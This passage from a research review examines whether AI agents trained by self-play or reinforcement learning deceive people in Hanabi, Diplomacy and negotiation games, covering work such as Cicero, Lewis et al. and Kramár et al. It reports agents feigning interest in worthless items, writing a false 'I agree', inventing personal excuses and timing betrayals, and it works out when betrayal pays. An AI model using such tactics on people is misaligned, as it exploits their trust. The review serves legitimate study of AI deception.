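Comparing novices with experienced players may help distinguish confusion from deception. Experienced Hanabi players rated the Other-Play agent much lower than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Experts have their own conventions and notice when a partner breaks them. Deception should instead hurt beginners more. One could test this in the Diplomacy tournament by comparing how beginners and experts fared against BRBot and DORA.

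The Hanabi result is limited evidence about self-play. Other-Play was designed to avoid private codes, so people might have disliked an ordinary self-play agent even more. SmartBot wasn't trained on human play either, so the experiment compares a partner people could follow with one they couldn't, and doesn't show what effect anchoring has. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork (2026)* later developed questionnaires on how cooperative a partner seems, partly from Hanabi games with 94 people. Researchers could use such questionnaires in Diplomacy, with added questions about betrayal.

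### Why a better partner can be a better exploiter

An agent needs to predict people's moves in order to cooperate with them. It can't support a neighbour's attack without knowing which attack the neighbour is planning. But it can use the same ability to predict when the neighbour will leave a border unguarded.

Suppose an agent has just supported a neighbour and could now attack a province behind the neighbour's lines. If the province is undefended, the attack gains it two supply centres. If the province is defended, the attack fails and the quarrel costs it one. People leave the province open 60% of the time after receiving support, but copies of the agent do so only 10% of the time. These numbers are invented. An agent that expects its neighbour to behave like a copy predicts an average loss of

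0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7

centres, and stays at peace. An agent with an accurate model of people predicts an average gain of

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8,

and attacks. The better it understands human trust, the more it can gain by betraying it.

An accurate model of human players also predicts revenge. If the victim's retaliation over the rest of the game would lose the agent more than 0.8 centres on average, the attack is a net loss and the agent does not make it. DORA attacked people without accounting for their resentment. An agent trained with human-like partners can learn to avoid such attacks, but its reward still favours betrayal when the victim is too weak to retaliate or the game is about to end.

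The reviews describe both restraint and exploitation. Diplodocus-High spared weak allies in the games Expert 2 reviewed. In one of the games Expert 1 reviewed, it exploited other players' mistakes to move into Scandinavia and reach the 18 centres needed to win.

The agents that the experts most wanted as partners also left the other players with the smallest share of the points. Every game's points add up to 100%, so the six people at a table with DORA averaged 14.5% each, while those at a table with Diplodocus-High averaged 12.2%.

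## Laboratory negotiations: trained bargainers facing people

Agents in no-press Diplomacy can mislead people only through their moves, but agents that bargain in English can also misstate what they want. Since 2017, researchers have trained several such agents and had people negotiate with them. An influential early one practised against a partner whose parameters were frozen, although its developers called the method self-play.

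### Deal or No Deal

For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues had pairs of online workers play the item-division game with five to seven books, hats and balls. The whole collection was worth 10 points to each player, but their private values for the items differed enough that they could never both score 10. After chatting, each player separately entered the deal they thought they had made. If the entries conflicted, both scored zero. Players could also give up after ten turns, which also scored zero. The researchers collected 5,808 dialogues, about 80% of which ended in a deal.

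They then built their agent in stages:

1. A neural network learned to imitate the dialogues, predicting the words of both players and the final division. It wrote fluent English but was too willing to compromise.
2. The researchers made two copies of this network and froze one. The other negotiated with it and learned from the scores. Its words became more probable when its score beat the running average, and less probable when the score fell short.
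3. After every four of these updates, the learning copy received one imitation update on the human dialogues, to keep its language human.
4. During a negotiation, the agent could also plan ahead with "rollouts". It drafted ten possible messages, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the one with the highest average score.

Lewis and colleagues froze the partner because the agents drifted away from human language when both were updated, so this was not strictly self-play. In the planning step, the network also simulates the partner, generating the other side's replies in each rollout.

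The imitation updates restrained reinforcement learning more than they restrained planning. In a test on conversations between people, each system ranked 2,083 human messages by how likely it was to send them next. The message the person had actually sent ranked about 522nd on average for the imitation model and 518th after reinforcement learning, which is almost no change. With rollouts added, it ranked 860th. Planning picks messages by their expected score, and the imitation updates don't correct that choice.

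### Better scores in training, fewer deals with people

The researchers tested four versions of the agent against the frozen imitation and against people. In this table the agent's average score comes first, and failed negotiations count as zero:

| Agent | Against the frozen imitation | Against people | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
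| With rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

The full agent scored almost twice as much as the frozen imitation. It also outscored people, by 4.6 points to 4.2, which Lewis and colleagues present as a success. But the plain imitation had scored 4.7 against people, so the extra training and planning did not raise the agent's average score against them. People averaged 5.8 points against the imitation but only 4.2 against the full agent.

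When the full agent reached a deal with a person, it averaged 8.0 points, compared with the imitation's 6.2. It lost this advantage because so many people refused to deal. The trained agents tended to keep rephrasing the same demand, which worked better on the frozen imitation than on people. Lewis and colleagues report that people often preferred to leave with nothing rather than give in to an uncompromising opponent, much as responders do in the ultimatum game.

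Prejudice against machines is unlikely to explain the refusals, because the researchers told participants they were negotiating with other people, and few seemed to realise they weren't.

### The valueless books

Lewis and colleagues also reported that their agents had "learnt to deceive". They found numerous cases in which an agent first showed interest in an item worth nothing to it and later "compromised" by giving the item up.

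In one example, the players had four books, two hats and a ball. The agent valued only the hats, at 5 points each. The person valued each book at 1 point, each hat at 2 and the ball at 2. The agent opened by offering the ball in exchange for everything else, including the books it had no use for. The person refused, saying that the ball wouldn't give them anything. The agent replied, "I need the hats and you can have the rest", and the person agreed. The agent scored 10 and the person 6.

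The example is weaker evidence of deception than it first appears. The agent never said that it valued the books, though its demand for them implied that it did. The person made the only false statement about an item's value, since the ball was worth 2 points to them. The final deal was also reasonable, because no other division would have given the worse-off player more than the 6 points the person received. For example, if each player had taken one hat and the person had kept everything else, the scores would have been 5 and 8.

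The opening demand counts as deception here only if it survived training or planning because it misled partners about what the agent wanted. That is plausible, because a concession looks more generous when the agent seems to value what it gives up. But people also open negotiations by asking for nearly everything, and the agent learned its language from them, so it may have copied the habit.

Comparing how often the imitation model and the optimised agent feigned interest would have helped to separate these explanations, but Lewis and colleagues don't report either rate. They say that people in the records were generally honest, which suggests that optimisation contributed to the feigned interest but doesn't show how much. They also didn't ask participants whether they felt misled.

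### A lie that leaves people satisfied

Asking might not have revealed the deception anyway. In the experiment by Gratch and colleagues, people accepted a liar's offer more often than the same offer from an honest partner, and thought it fairer. The researchers had worked out the lie mathematically, as the solution to what they call the misrepresentation game.

Suppose that issue i is worth aᵢ to the liar and bᵢ to the other player, and that the liar claims it is worth āᵢ. They receive shares xᵢ and yᵢ. The liar wants to maximise its true value, Σ aᵢxᵢ, but the deal must look efficient, and the liar must not seem to come out ahead:

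Σ āᵢxᵢ ≤ Σ bᵢyᵢ.

Gratch and colleagues cite a proof that, when all the issues can be divided into the same number of parts, the best lie is the fixed-pie lie, in which the liar claims to have exactly the same preferences as the partner. For example, a liar values a pear at 3, a banana at 2 and an apple at 1, while the partner's values are the reverse. If both are honest, the liar takes the pear, the partner takes the apple, and they halve the banana, for 4 points each. If the liar claims to share the partner's values, it can give up the apple with apparent reluctance and keep the pear and banana. The partner gets 3 points and thinks the liar also got 3, but the liar got 5.

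This lie requires knowing the partner's preferences. An agent that lies too early can trap itself by pretending to love apples before it learns that the partner dislikes them. In simulated negotiations by Gratch and colleagues where the agent had to learn preferences by asking, an honest agent sometimes did better than the lying ones.

A third group of participants read a dialogue in which the partner asked about their preferences but revealed none of its own. They disliked this partner, though not the liar, and only 56% accepted its offer, about as many as for the honest partner and far fewer than for the liar.

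People who met Lewis and colleagues' agent could likewise have been deceived about the books and left content.

### "I agree", followed by a counter-offer

Lewis and colleagues' agent also had a habit of opening messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then proposing different terms. Human partners noticed this and found it frustrating.

The researchers suggest that the frozen imitation had learned a pattern from the human records, where messages that begin with "I agree" usually come at the end of a negotiation and the other player rarely bargains further. An agent could therefore make the imitation more likely to accept a new demand by putting "I agree" in front of it.

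If that explanation is right, this is better evidence of learned deception than the case of the valueless books, because the words have a plain meaning, they are false, and training or planning favoured them because of how the partner reacted. It also resembles the earlier example of the seller who always says "good" to a buyer that never learns, since a copy that was still learning would soon have stopped believing the claim.

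The imitation updates did not prevent the habit. People very often write "I agree", so imitation makes the phrase more likely. Combining it with a counter-offer makes it false.

### Teaching an agent that people walk away

Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, argue that the frozen partner made the agent stubborn. The partner was trained to imitate human dialogues, and because about 80% of those ended in a deal, it learned to agree to almost anything. In one example, it gives up a hat worth 7 points to it and accepts a deal worth nothing. An agent that trains with such a partner never learns that demanding too much can lose it the deal.

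When this agent negotiated with a copy of itself, both kept repeating their demands, and each averaged only 1.07 points. They averaged 6.23 points when they reached an agreement, which implies that only about one negotiation in six succeeded.

Chawla and colleagues then trained six agents for the same task. Some received their own score as the reward. Others received their own score minus 0.75 times the gap between the two players' scores, which penalises an unequal deal in either direction. Each kind trained against one of three frozen partners: the original imitation, an agent already trained with the fairness reward, or a hard bargainer already trained to maximise its own score. A negotiation that reached 20 messages counted as a failure. About 100 people then negotiated with each agent, and rated on a five-point scale how satisfied they were and how much they liked it:

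| Reward | Frozen training partner | Agent's points | Person's points | No deal | Satisfaction | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | Imitation | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% | 3.63 | 2.93 |
| Own score | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% | 3.49 | 3.01 |
| Own score | Hard bargainer | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% | 3.96 | 3.50 |
| Fairness | Imitation | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% | 4.24 | 3.87 |
| Fairness | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% | 4.33 | 3.79 |
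| Fairness | Hard bargainer | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% | 4.23 | 3.87 |

The first and third rows show the effect of the training partner most clearly because the reward is the same in both. Training against the hard bargainer halved the number of failed negotiations and gave people about a point and a half more. People also liked that agent better. Nobody had told it to care about its partner, but it had learned that it would get nothing unless it made concessions.

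The hard bargainer had itself been trained against the imitation. The agent in the third row had therefore gone through something like a single step of self-play, practising against an earlier, frozen version of the same kind of agent. This is some evidence that self-play can make a bargainer easier to deal with, but it covers only one step. When Chawla and colleagues tried to train an agent without keeping its partner fixed, the training became unstable.

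The reward used in training affected people's opinions of the agents more than the training partner did. People clearly preferred the agents trained for fairness, although the six agents' own scores did not differ significantly. The training partner's effect on satisfaction was only marginally significant. People who negotiated with the fair agents also tended to earn more points, so they may simply have liked doing well. The survey asked about satisfaction and liking but not honesty, so we don't know which agent people thought had lied to them.

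### Selfish and prosocial copies

Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018), in *Prosocial or Selfish?*, trained both sides of a negotiation at once. Their agents bargained over which of six clauses to include in a contract. Each clause helped or harmed each side by an amount only that side knew, and either side could earn at most 12 points. An offer was a string of six ones and zeros, with a one for each clause to include. The two sides reached a deal when one repeated the other's offer.

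A selfish agent's reward was the points it earned. A prosocial agent received its points only if both sides gained and no other deal could have helped one side without hurting the other; otherwise it lost half a point. Both kinds of agent lost half a point if the negotiation failed.

The researchers used no human data, but they limited what the agents could learn. The neural network chose only how many clauses to change in the other side's offer, and a fixed rule then made the changes that benefited the agent most. This made it hard for the agents to develop a private code, which the researchers feared would make them unsuitable for negotiating with people.

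Afterwards, 38 of the researchers' colleagues played three rounds against each agent. Scores are shares of the 12-point maximum:

| Agent | Trained with | Agent's score | Person's score | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | Prosocial | 0.58 | 0.62 | 87% |
| Prosocial | Selfish | 0.57 | 0.57 | 93% |
| Selfish | Selfish | 0.58 | 0.44 | 74% |
| Selfish | Prosocial | 0.61 | 0.39 | 72% |

The selfish agents outscored their human partners about three times as often as their partners outscored them, but they earned hardly more than the prosocial agents. Similarly, Lewis and colleagues' full agent earned no more than the imitation agent. In both experiments, the harder bargainer mainly made people worse off.

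The selfish agent that had trained with an accommodating partner also took slightly more from people than the one that had trained with another selfish agent. Chawla and colleagues' results would predict a difference in this direction, but it is small and the researchers did not test its significance. Participants also earned a bonus for each game in which they beat the agent, which gave them an extra reason to refuse any deal that left them with less than the agent. The agents could not use language, so they could not tell verbal lies, and the researchers did not collect ratings.

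### How a copy learns to threaten

Chang's self-play bargainers show how a learning partner can force concessions. One network offered a division of three goods, and another accepted or rejected it. At the start, the second network accepted any offer that gave it something, so the first kept nearly everything. After about 1,600 rounds of training, the second network began to let some negotiations end without a deal, and both sides' rewards fell to −1. The first network then started to offer more.

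This was the non-credible threat mentioned earlier, and it worked because the second network sometimes carried it out. An agent can't learn this by training against a frozen imitation that nearly always agrees. Chang didn't test the agents with people, who might see a partner that occasionally wrecks a good deal as irrational or spiteful, even though it hasn't lied.

### Building fairness into the reward

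Shea and Yu (2024), in *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, tried to keep an agent acceptable to people without training it on human negotiations. Their agent sold a used car. At each step, a language model, GPT-3.5, generated five plausible prices, and a second network, trained by self-play, estimated the outcome of each. The reward was highest for an even split and negative if the agent got less than half. Because the agent considered only the prices GPT-3.5 generated, the language model served as a loose substitute for an anchor policy.

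Thirty people each bargained with this agent and with ordinary GPT-4. The seller could accept as little as $12,500 and the buyer could pay up to $13,500, so $13,000 was the even split. The trained agent bargained harder than GPT-4, and its deals were also closer to even, averaging $13,032 compared with $12,702. Its buyers kept an average of about $468 of the $1,000 at stake, compared with $798 for GPT-4's buyers.

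People did not seem to hold this against it. They rated it 4.10 out of 5 as a negotiator, compared with 4.00 or 3.97 for GPT-4, and found the two about equally human-like. But they were judging skill, and Shea and Yu didn't ask about trust or honesty. The researchers also removed conversations in which a participant walked away from a profitable deal, which they considered irrational or a misunderstanding. Those participants may have been the ones who felt badly treated. But all of these conversations were with GPT-4, so removing them probably made GPT-4 look better, if anything.

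Aghazada and colleagues (2026) use human data more directly in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*. After finding that language models' usual strategies often diverge from people's preferences about bargaining, they fine-tune the models on those preferences.

### Language models that practise with themselves

Lewis and colleagues couldn't train two copies at the same time without losing human language. Seven years later, in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) managed it on the same task with GPT-3.5, a much larger model already trained on a vast amount of human text. In each of up to ten rounds, two copies played 500 games, and then they fine-tuned the model on the dialogues that scored above average. Both players used the new version in the next round. The training didn't penalize the model for departing from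 human play.

Each player's reward was X + wY, where X is the number of points the player got from its own items and Y is the number the other player got from theirs. With w = 0, players were rewarded only for their own items, as in the original task. With w = 1 the reward was fully cooperative, and with w = −1 one player's gain was the other's loss.

People then played 1,175 games against the cooperative agents and those trained on the original task. In the original task, the model's average score with people rose from 0.8 before training to 4.9 at its best. In the cooperative version, the average rose from 4.6 to 11.6, then began to fall before the tenth round.

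The model had mostly learned to complete games by reaching a valid deal. In the original task, it did so with people in 13.3% of games before training and 76.5% afterwards. Among games that ended in a deal, further training did not improve its score with people (correlation −0.04). So this model did not become a harder bargainer, unlike the one that trained against a frozen imitation.

The trained model also made fewer false statements. Liao and colleagues had GPT-4 check the games between copies for messages that misstated the player's values, proposed impossible divisions or contradicted an agreement. These fell from 27% of messages to 6% in the original task, and from 24% to 4% in the cooperative one. The researchers conclude that being mostly honest can be a reasonable strategy even when the players' interests partly conflict.

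That conclusion is reasonable, but the figures mix lies with mistakes. The untrained model often invented items or lost track of its own values, and training would reduce these errors even if it had no effect on deliberate lying. The researchers counted errors only in games between copies, so the rate with people may differ. They contrast their result with an increase in lying that they attribute to Lewis and colleagues, who never measured a rate of lying and did not use a live partner.

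In the strictly competitive version, however, the model learned to enter the items the other player should receive instead of its own. Suppose two copies agree that one gets the hats and the other the books. The first enters the books and the second enters the hats, so their entries are still compatible. But if a person agreed to take the books, both the person and the agent would enter the books, and both would score zero. In preliminary tests, about 95% of games with people ended without a deal.

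Self-play theory predicts private conventions like this one, though this one appeared in a zero-sum game, where the copies had less to gain from coordinating. Liao and colleagues explain that few of these games produced a valid deal, so the model learned from a small sample in which the inverted entries happened to work. A person whose agreement collapsed this way might well accuse the agent of breaking its word, although the agent gained nothing from the collapse.

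The model kept to ordinary English in the other two versions. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the model to drift, or that larger language models are less prone to drift. Fine-tuning the model on 300 human games before self-play made little difference. It then scored 4.8 with people before any self-play, 5.7 after two rounds and 5.5 after a third.

### Honesty with frozen and live partners

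In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, with both kinds of partner and measured its honesty. A buyer and a seller each had a private limit on the price. Each round, both sent a message and a price, for up to six rounds. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Each agent's reward was its share of the available gain.

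In some runs, only the buyer or only the seller learned, playing against the untrained model. In others, one model played both roles and learned from both. A KL penalty in every run held the agent close to the untrained language model, not to an imitation of human bargainers. Another model, GPT-5.2, rated honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (complete helpfulness).

Honesty fell with both kinds of partner. Against the frozen partner, it dropped by 0.35 points for trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for trained sellers. In one run, the seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money by trading. With live copies, the seller's honesty dropped by 0.24 to 0.43 points, and fewer negotiations ended in a deal.

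The smaller drop with live copies fits the prediction that a partner that keeps learning makes deception less worthwhile. But the players had different information about each other's limits in the two comparisons, so the gap may not be due to the training partner. The live-copy result shows that self-play doesn't make an agent honest, even with a penalty for moving away from its starting point.

Buyers trained with live copies became slightly more trusting, by about 0.15 points on a similar scale, contrary to the theory that a buyer that trains with a dishonest seller should learn to ignore what the seller says. The design of the game may explain this. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, so some price was always good for both, and a buyer who refused to deal earned nothing. In the earlier seller example, the buyer lost money on average by trusting the seller, so it had more reason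 to stop.

It is also unclear how much the agents relied on false statements. When the researchers removed the messages, buyers trained against a frozen seller lost almost all of their price advantage, so they had been using language to get better prices. Trained sellers kept their higher prices without messages, but in one setting they closed only 2.5% of deals instead of 63%. The sellers seem to have got their prices through aggressive offers and used messages to get those offers accepted.

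No people bargained with these agents. One of the researchers scored 20 negotiations, which was the only human check on the honesty ratings. A second language model ranked the experiments in nearly the same order of honesty, although it gave different absolute scores. Neither model's ratings can show whether a human buyer would have believed the seller or felt cheated afterwards.

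## Games in which players label the lies: Diplomacy with messages

Cicero is Meta's agent for full-press Diplomacy, the version with private messages. It learned to choose orders through anchored self-play, but to write messages only by imitating people. One group of researchers has asked people whether Cicero lied to them. A different group, which tested trained bargainers on people, didn't ask whether the bargainers had lied.

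### How Cicero chose its orders and its words

In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe how they built the agent from records of 125,261 online games, 40,408 of which included the players' messages. On each turn, Cicero works as follows:

1. It predicts every other player's orders with a version of DiL-piKL, anchored to what people tend to do after the same private conversation.
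2. It chooses its own orders in response to those predictions.
3. Before writing to a player, it picks the orders it would like that player to give. From those the player seems fairly likely to give, it takes the ones that help Cicero most.
4. A language model writes a message to fit both sets of orders, which together are called the intent.
5. Filters discard messages that look nonsensical, contradict the intent or would weaken Cicero's position.
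6. Whenever Cicero sends or receives a message, it recalculates its plan. When the turn ends, it submits the latest one.

In step 2, Cicero picks the orders a that maximise

u(a) + λ log τ(a),

where u(a) is its expected score, τ(a) is the probability that a person would give those orders after the same conversations, and λ is 0.003. Suppose people who have made a certain promise keep it 99% of the time. Breaking it then carries an extra penalty of 0.003 · log 99, or about 0.014, on a scale where an outright win is worth 1 and the average player gets 0.14. A betrayal has to gain Cicero only 1.4 percentage points of score to be worthwhile. Like Diplodocus, Cicero generally expects others to stay closer to human play than it does itself. It predicts them using values of λ from 0.001 to 0.3, which it then adjusts for how uncertain the position is. At 0.3, the same betrayal would have to be worth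 1.38, more than an entire win.

Bakhtin and colleagues explain that simulating conversations during self-play would have taken an extremely large amount of computation. The copies therefore played without messages, and self-play trained only the networks that propose orders and estimate the value of positions. Because no message ever earned a reward, self-play could teach Cicero when attacking a neighbour is worthwhile, but not what to write to the neighbour beforehand.

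Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. It averaged 25.8% of the points, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. The researchers didn't tell the players that one of them was an AI. One player mentioned a suspicion in the chat after a game, but no message during play suggested that anyone had noticed.

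Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, also report simulations in which various agents each played with six frozen imitations of people. An agent's score depended almost entirely on how many messages it sent, and their content had no visible effect. People who exchange many friendly messages usually treat each other well, and the imitations had learned to respond to the number of messages. The simulations suggest that if Cicero had learned to write messages by being rewarded for beating such imitations, it would probably have learned to send them many friendly messages, much as BRBot sent friendly signals to every neighbour in no-press Diplomacy. Against copies of Cicero, sending more messages made almost no difference to an agent's score.

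### What its makers meant by honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They used "honest" to mean that its messages should match the orders it planned to give when it wrote them.

To achieve this, they had to teach the language model which plan each human message expressed. They trained another model to predict orders from conversations, after removing the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest, judged by how likely the next message was to be something like "you lied to me last turn". They used this model's predictions to label every message with a plan. They didn't use the orders that the player went on to give, because players lie and change their minds. The language model so learned to offer support when the plan included support.

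Two expert players on the research team judged 93% of Cicero's messages, before filtering, to be consistent with its plan. A filter then removed messages that made Cicero's planned orders seem less likely. In a test set, it caught 65% of the messages that didn't match the plan.

Even when it worked, the guarantee covered only Cicero's orders for the current turn. Plans for later turns, which also went into the intent, came from a model of what people would do, because this was faster than calculating them. A promise to help next spring therefore reflected what a human player might plausibly intend, rather than a move Cicero's planner had calculated. The intent also contained nothing about past events, other players' conversations or Cicero itself.

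Another filter discouraged Cicero from being too candid. A program that always announces its orders will warn its victims, which Brown and colleagues compare to telling an opponent in rock-paper-scissors that you are about to play rock. The program predicted how the recipient would respond to each of eight candidate messages and, if their likely effects differed enough, discarded the three that were worst for Cicero's plan. If Cicero was about to attack, a reassurance would score better than a warning. The other filter should have caught a plain denial, since it would make the planned attack seem less likely. The remaining messages would often be vague or friendly and not mention the attack. They could still give the recipient a false belief, and the program would then have selected the message partly for that effect.

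### Did Cicero plan to deceive?

Published accounts disagree about whether Cicero lies. Vice headlined an early press report *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, while Park and colleagues called Cicero "an expert liar". They searched its game transcripts and found several cases in which it broke agreements or made false statements.

In Park and colleagues' main example, Cicero played France. It first agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, which mattered to England's defence, and then promised to defend England if anyone invaded. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception because Cicero had arranged the betrayal before making the promise.

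In 2022, Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, had already offered an explanation for apparent betrayals. He wrote that the agent's messages correspond to what it currently plans to do, but that "sometimes it changes its mind", according to *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay critical of Meta. Meta later replied to Park and colleagues that its models were "trained solely to play the game Diplomacy", which doesn't dispute the examples. The blog Prophecy Update (2024) quotes this reply from a statement to the New York Post.

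Lewis's explanation relies on a real distinction between lying and breaking a commitment. A player who promises support while already planning to attack is lying, but one who promises it sincerely, then sees a better move and takes it, has broken a commitment without lying. The difference matters for judging what a training method has taught an agent, even if it may not matter to the player who is attacked.

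In the North Sea case, the order of the messages makes it hard to believe that Cicero simply changed its plan. *We need to talk about Cicero* grants that Cicero could technically have changed its plan after every message, but calls this reading absurd. The essay argues that only a message's effect on the other player should determine whether it is a lie, and that Cicero lied often by this standard.

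For a human player the reading would be absurd, but Cicero's design makes it somewhat more plausible. To keep up with fast games, Brown and colleagues ran each conversation on a separate, independent machine, so the one writing to England may have been using a different plan from the one writing to Germany. The promise to England was also conditional, and an intent is just a list of orders, so it can't express "if anyone invades". Cicero may have produced the promise because people often say such things to a neighbour. This is speculation, and settling it would require comparing each message with the plan Cicero held when it sent that message, which can't be done from a transcript of messages and orders alone.

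Another of Park and colleagues' examples is a clear falsehood that has little to do with strategy. After a ten-minute technical failure, a player asked Cicero where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Brown and colleagues report that the language model tended to invent details of a personal life because human players often chat about theirs, and that they blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this. The excuse may have helped Cicero pass as human, as Park and colleagues point out, but nothing in its training rewarded it for doing so.

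The examples show that Cicero sometimes misled people badly. But Park and colleagues chose them because they were striking, so we can't tell from them how often this happened or whether human players did it more often.

### Twenty-four games with labelled messages

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured this directly. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. In total, people filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99. The players came from Diplomacy forums and earned at least $70 for a game of about three hours. They knew they would face a bot, but not which players it controlled.

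People labelled every message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and every message they received as true or a lie. They also guessed which opponents were AI, and entered their planned orders before each round of talks. To find broken commitments, a program extracted promised moves from the messages and compared them with the final orders.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Recipient thought it was a lie | Sender called it a lie | Detected broken commitments |
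|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 14.4% | – | 0.76% |
| Person to another person | 2,276 | 7.1% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | – | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | – | – | 0.57% |

People suspected Cicero's messages twice as often as each other's, although Cicero broke its commitments to them about half as often per message as they broke theirs to each other. The survey answers also showed less trust in the AI players. Of 42 responses, 45% agreed that the human players had communicated transparently, and 17% agreed that the AI players had.

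People also admitted lying more often to Cicero than to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues give the rates as 3.7% for lies to Cicero and 0.6% for lies to people, but both are shares of all the messages that people sent, and they sent more than twice as many to Cicero as to each other. The table instead divides the lies to each kind of recipient by the messages sent to that kind, which reduces the difference from about sixfold to less than threefold. The researchers suggest that people lied to Cicero because they thought it wouldn't hold a grudge. *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), an account from USC Viterbi, the engineering school of one of the researchers, reports that people lied more once they had recognised Cicero as an AI.

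The comparison of broken commitments also depends on whether they are counted per message or per player. Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat and people about 107, so small talk lowers Cicero's per-message rate more. Per player per game, Cicero broke about 1.3 detected commitments and people about 1.4, which makes Cicero roughly as reliable as the people it played. The best measure would be the share of promises each side broke, but the published totals count messages rather than promises.

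Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 if it had been only as skilled as its opponents. Its messages seem to have contributed little. In 180 further games among copies of Cicero, the best form of communication gained a player only 0.2 supply centres over sending random old messages, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. When people had planned a different move, they adopted Cicero's suggestion 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions from other people. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, told USC Viterbi that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous". This evidence makes it hard to see Cicero as an expert liar, although an agent that persuades people only occasionally can still do so at a decisive moment.

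### Why people may have suspected Cicero

Players in these games knew there were bots at the table and learned to recognise them. On a scale where 1 means perfect identification, their average accuracy rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end. Some of the suspicion may therefore have been a reaction to AI in general. Players in Meta's league, who had no such warning, might have judged the same messages differently, but nobody asked them to label any. Data from the 24 games could be used for a partial check, by comparing how often people distrusted Cicero while they thought it was human with how often they did after identifying it as a bot.

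Cicero's mistakes could also look like lies. Brown and colleagues give an example from a test game in which Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move an army to Venice and later complained about the move. Italy protested that Cicero had suggested it. A person who did this would seem manipulative, but Cicero had only contradicted itself. The same confusion made people distrust a cooperative partner in Hanabi, but the Diplomacy players could label a message as a lie and had no way to record that it made no sense.

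People were also poor judges of each other. They admitted telling 45 lies to other people, and the recipients caught five. In a sample of 1,868 received messages, players marked 289 as lies, and an expert agreed with only five of those labels. Some of the other 284 messages may still have been lies, because in a similar sample of messages that people had sent, the expert recognised only three of the 75 that the senders called lies. Many lies in Diplomacy are about alliances and feelings, which no one can check against the orders.

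The program that detected broken commitments had the same limitation and made other errors. In a sample of 4,792 messages, it flagged 39, and experts agreed with 20 of them, a precision of 0.51. It missed another eight broken commitments. In one error, Italy agreed to retreat from Serbia if driven out, and the program recorded a promise to move into Serbia. If such errors were equally common for all senders, correcting for them would make Cicero look even better relative to people. But people may write more elliptically than Cicero, and if the program misread them more often, the true gap would be smaller. The evidence that Cicero broke fewer commitments per message is therefore weaker than the evidence that people suspected it more.

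Even so, the results make it hard to attribute Cicero's reputation to frequent broken promises. They are weaker evidence about self-play, because every game used the same agent. Testing whether anchoring made Cicero more trustworthy would have required a version with the same language model but an unanchored planner.

### Agreements, betrayal and punishment

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) examines when an agent benefits from keeping its word, which the games with Cicero leave open. The researchers replaced English with formal agreements, so that a program could tell exactly when an agent broke one. They started with DeepMind's no-press Diplomacy agents, which had learned by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning with no anchor. They stopped training these agents and added rules for negotiating.

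Under one set of rules, two players could agree not to attack each other for a turn. Under another, they could agree on exactly what each of their units would do next turn. The agents simulated how the turn might go under various agreements and looked for ones that benefited both sides. When agreements were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as those that couldn't.

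The researchers then let some agents break agreements. The most effective of these, called Conditional Deviators, assumed that their partners would keep their word and chose the best reply to that. In games against agents that always honoured their agreements, Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as their opponents, which never learned from being betrayed.

To discourage betrayal, Kramár and colleagues programmed two kinds of response. One kind of agent refused all further agreements with a player who had broken one. The other, the Sanctioning Agent, punished the traitor for the rest of the game. If Vᵢ is the agent's own estimated chance of winning and Vⱼ the traitor's, it chose moves that maximised

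Vᵢ − αVⱼ,

with α set to 1. Suppose one move raises its own chance from 20% to 22% and leaves the traitor at 20%, while another leaves its own chance at 20% but cuts the traitor's to 15%. The first scores 0.02 and the second 0.05, so it takes revenge even though this costs it two percentage points. When most players at the table did this, agents that broke agreements freely won less often than those that kept them.

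Finally, the researchers tuned an agent, the Learned Deviator, to choose the best moment to betray its opponents, six Sanctioning Agents. It kept every agreement until the immediate gain from breaking one was large enough and its opponents were too weak to retaliate effectively. The researchers adjusted only those two thresholds. With the best settings, it honoured 99.7% to 99.8% of its agreements and won 1.0% to 1.7% more often than its opponents.

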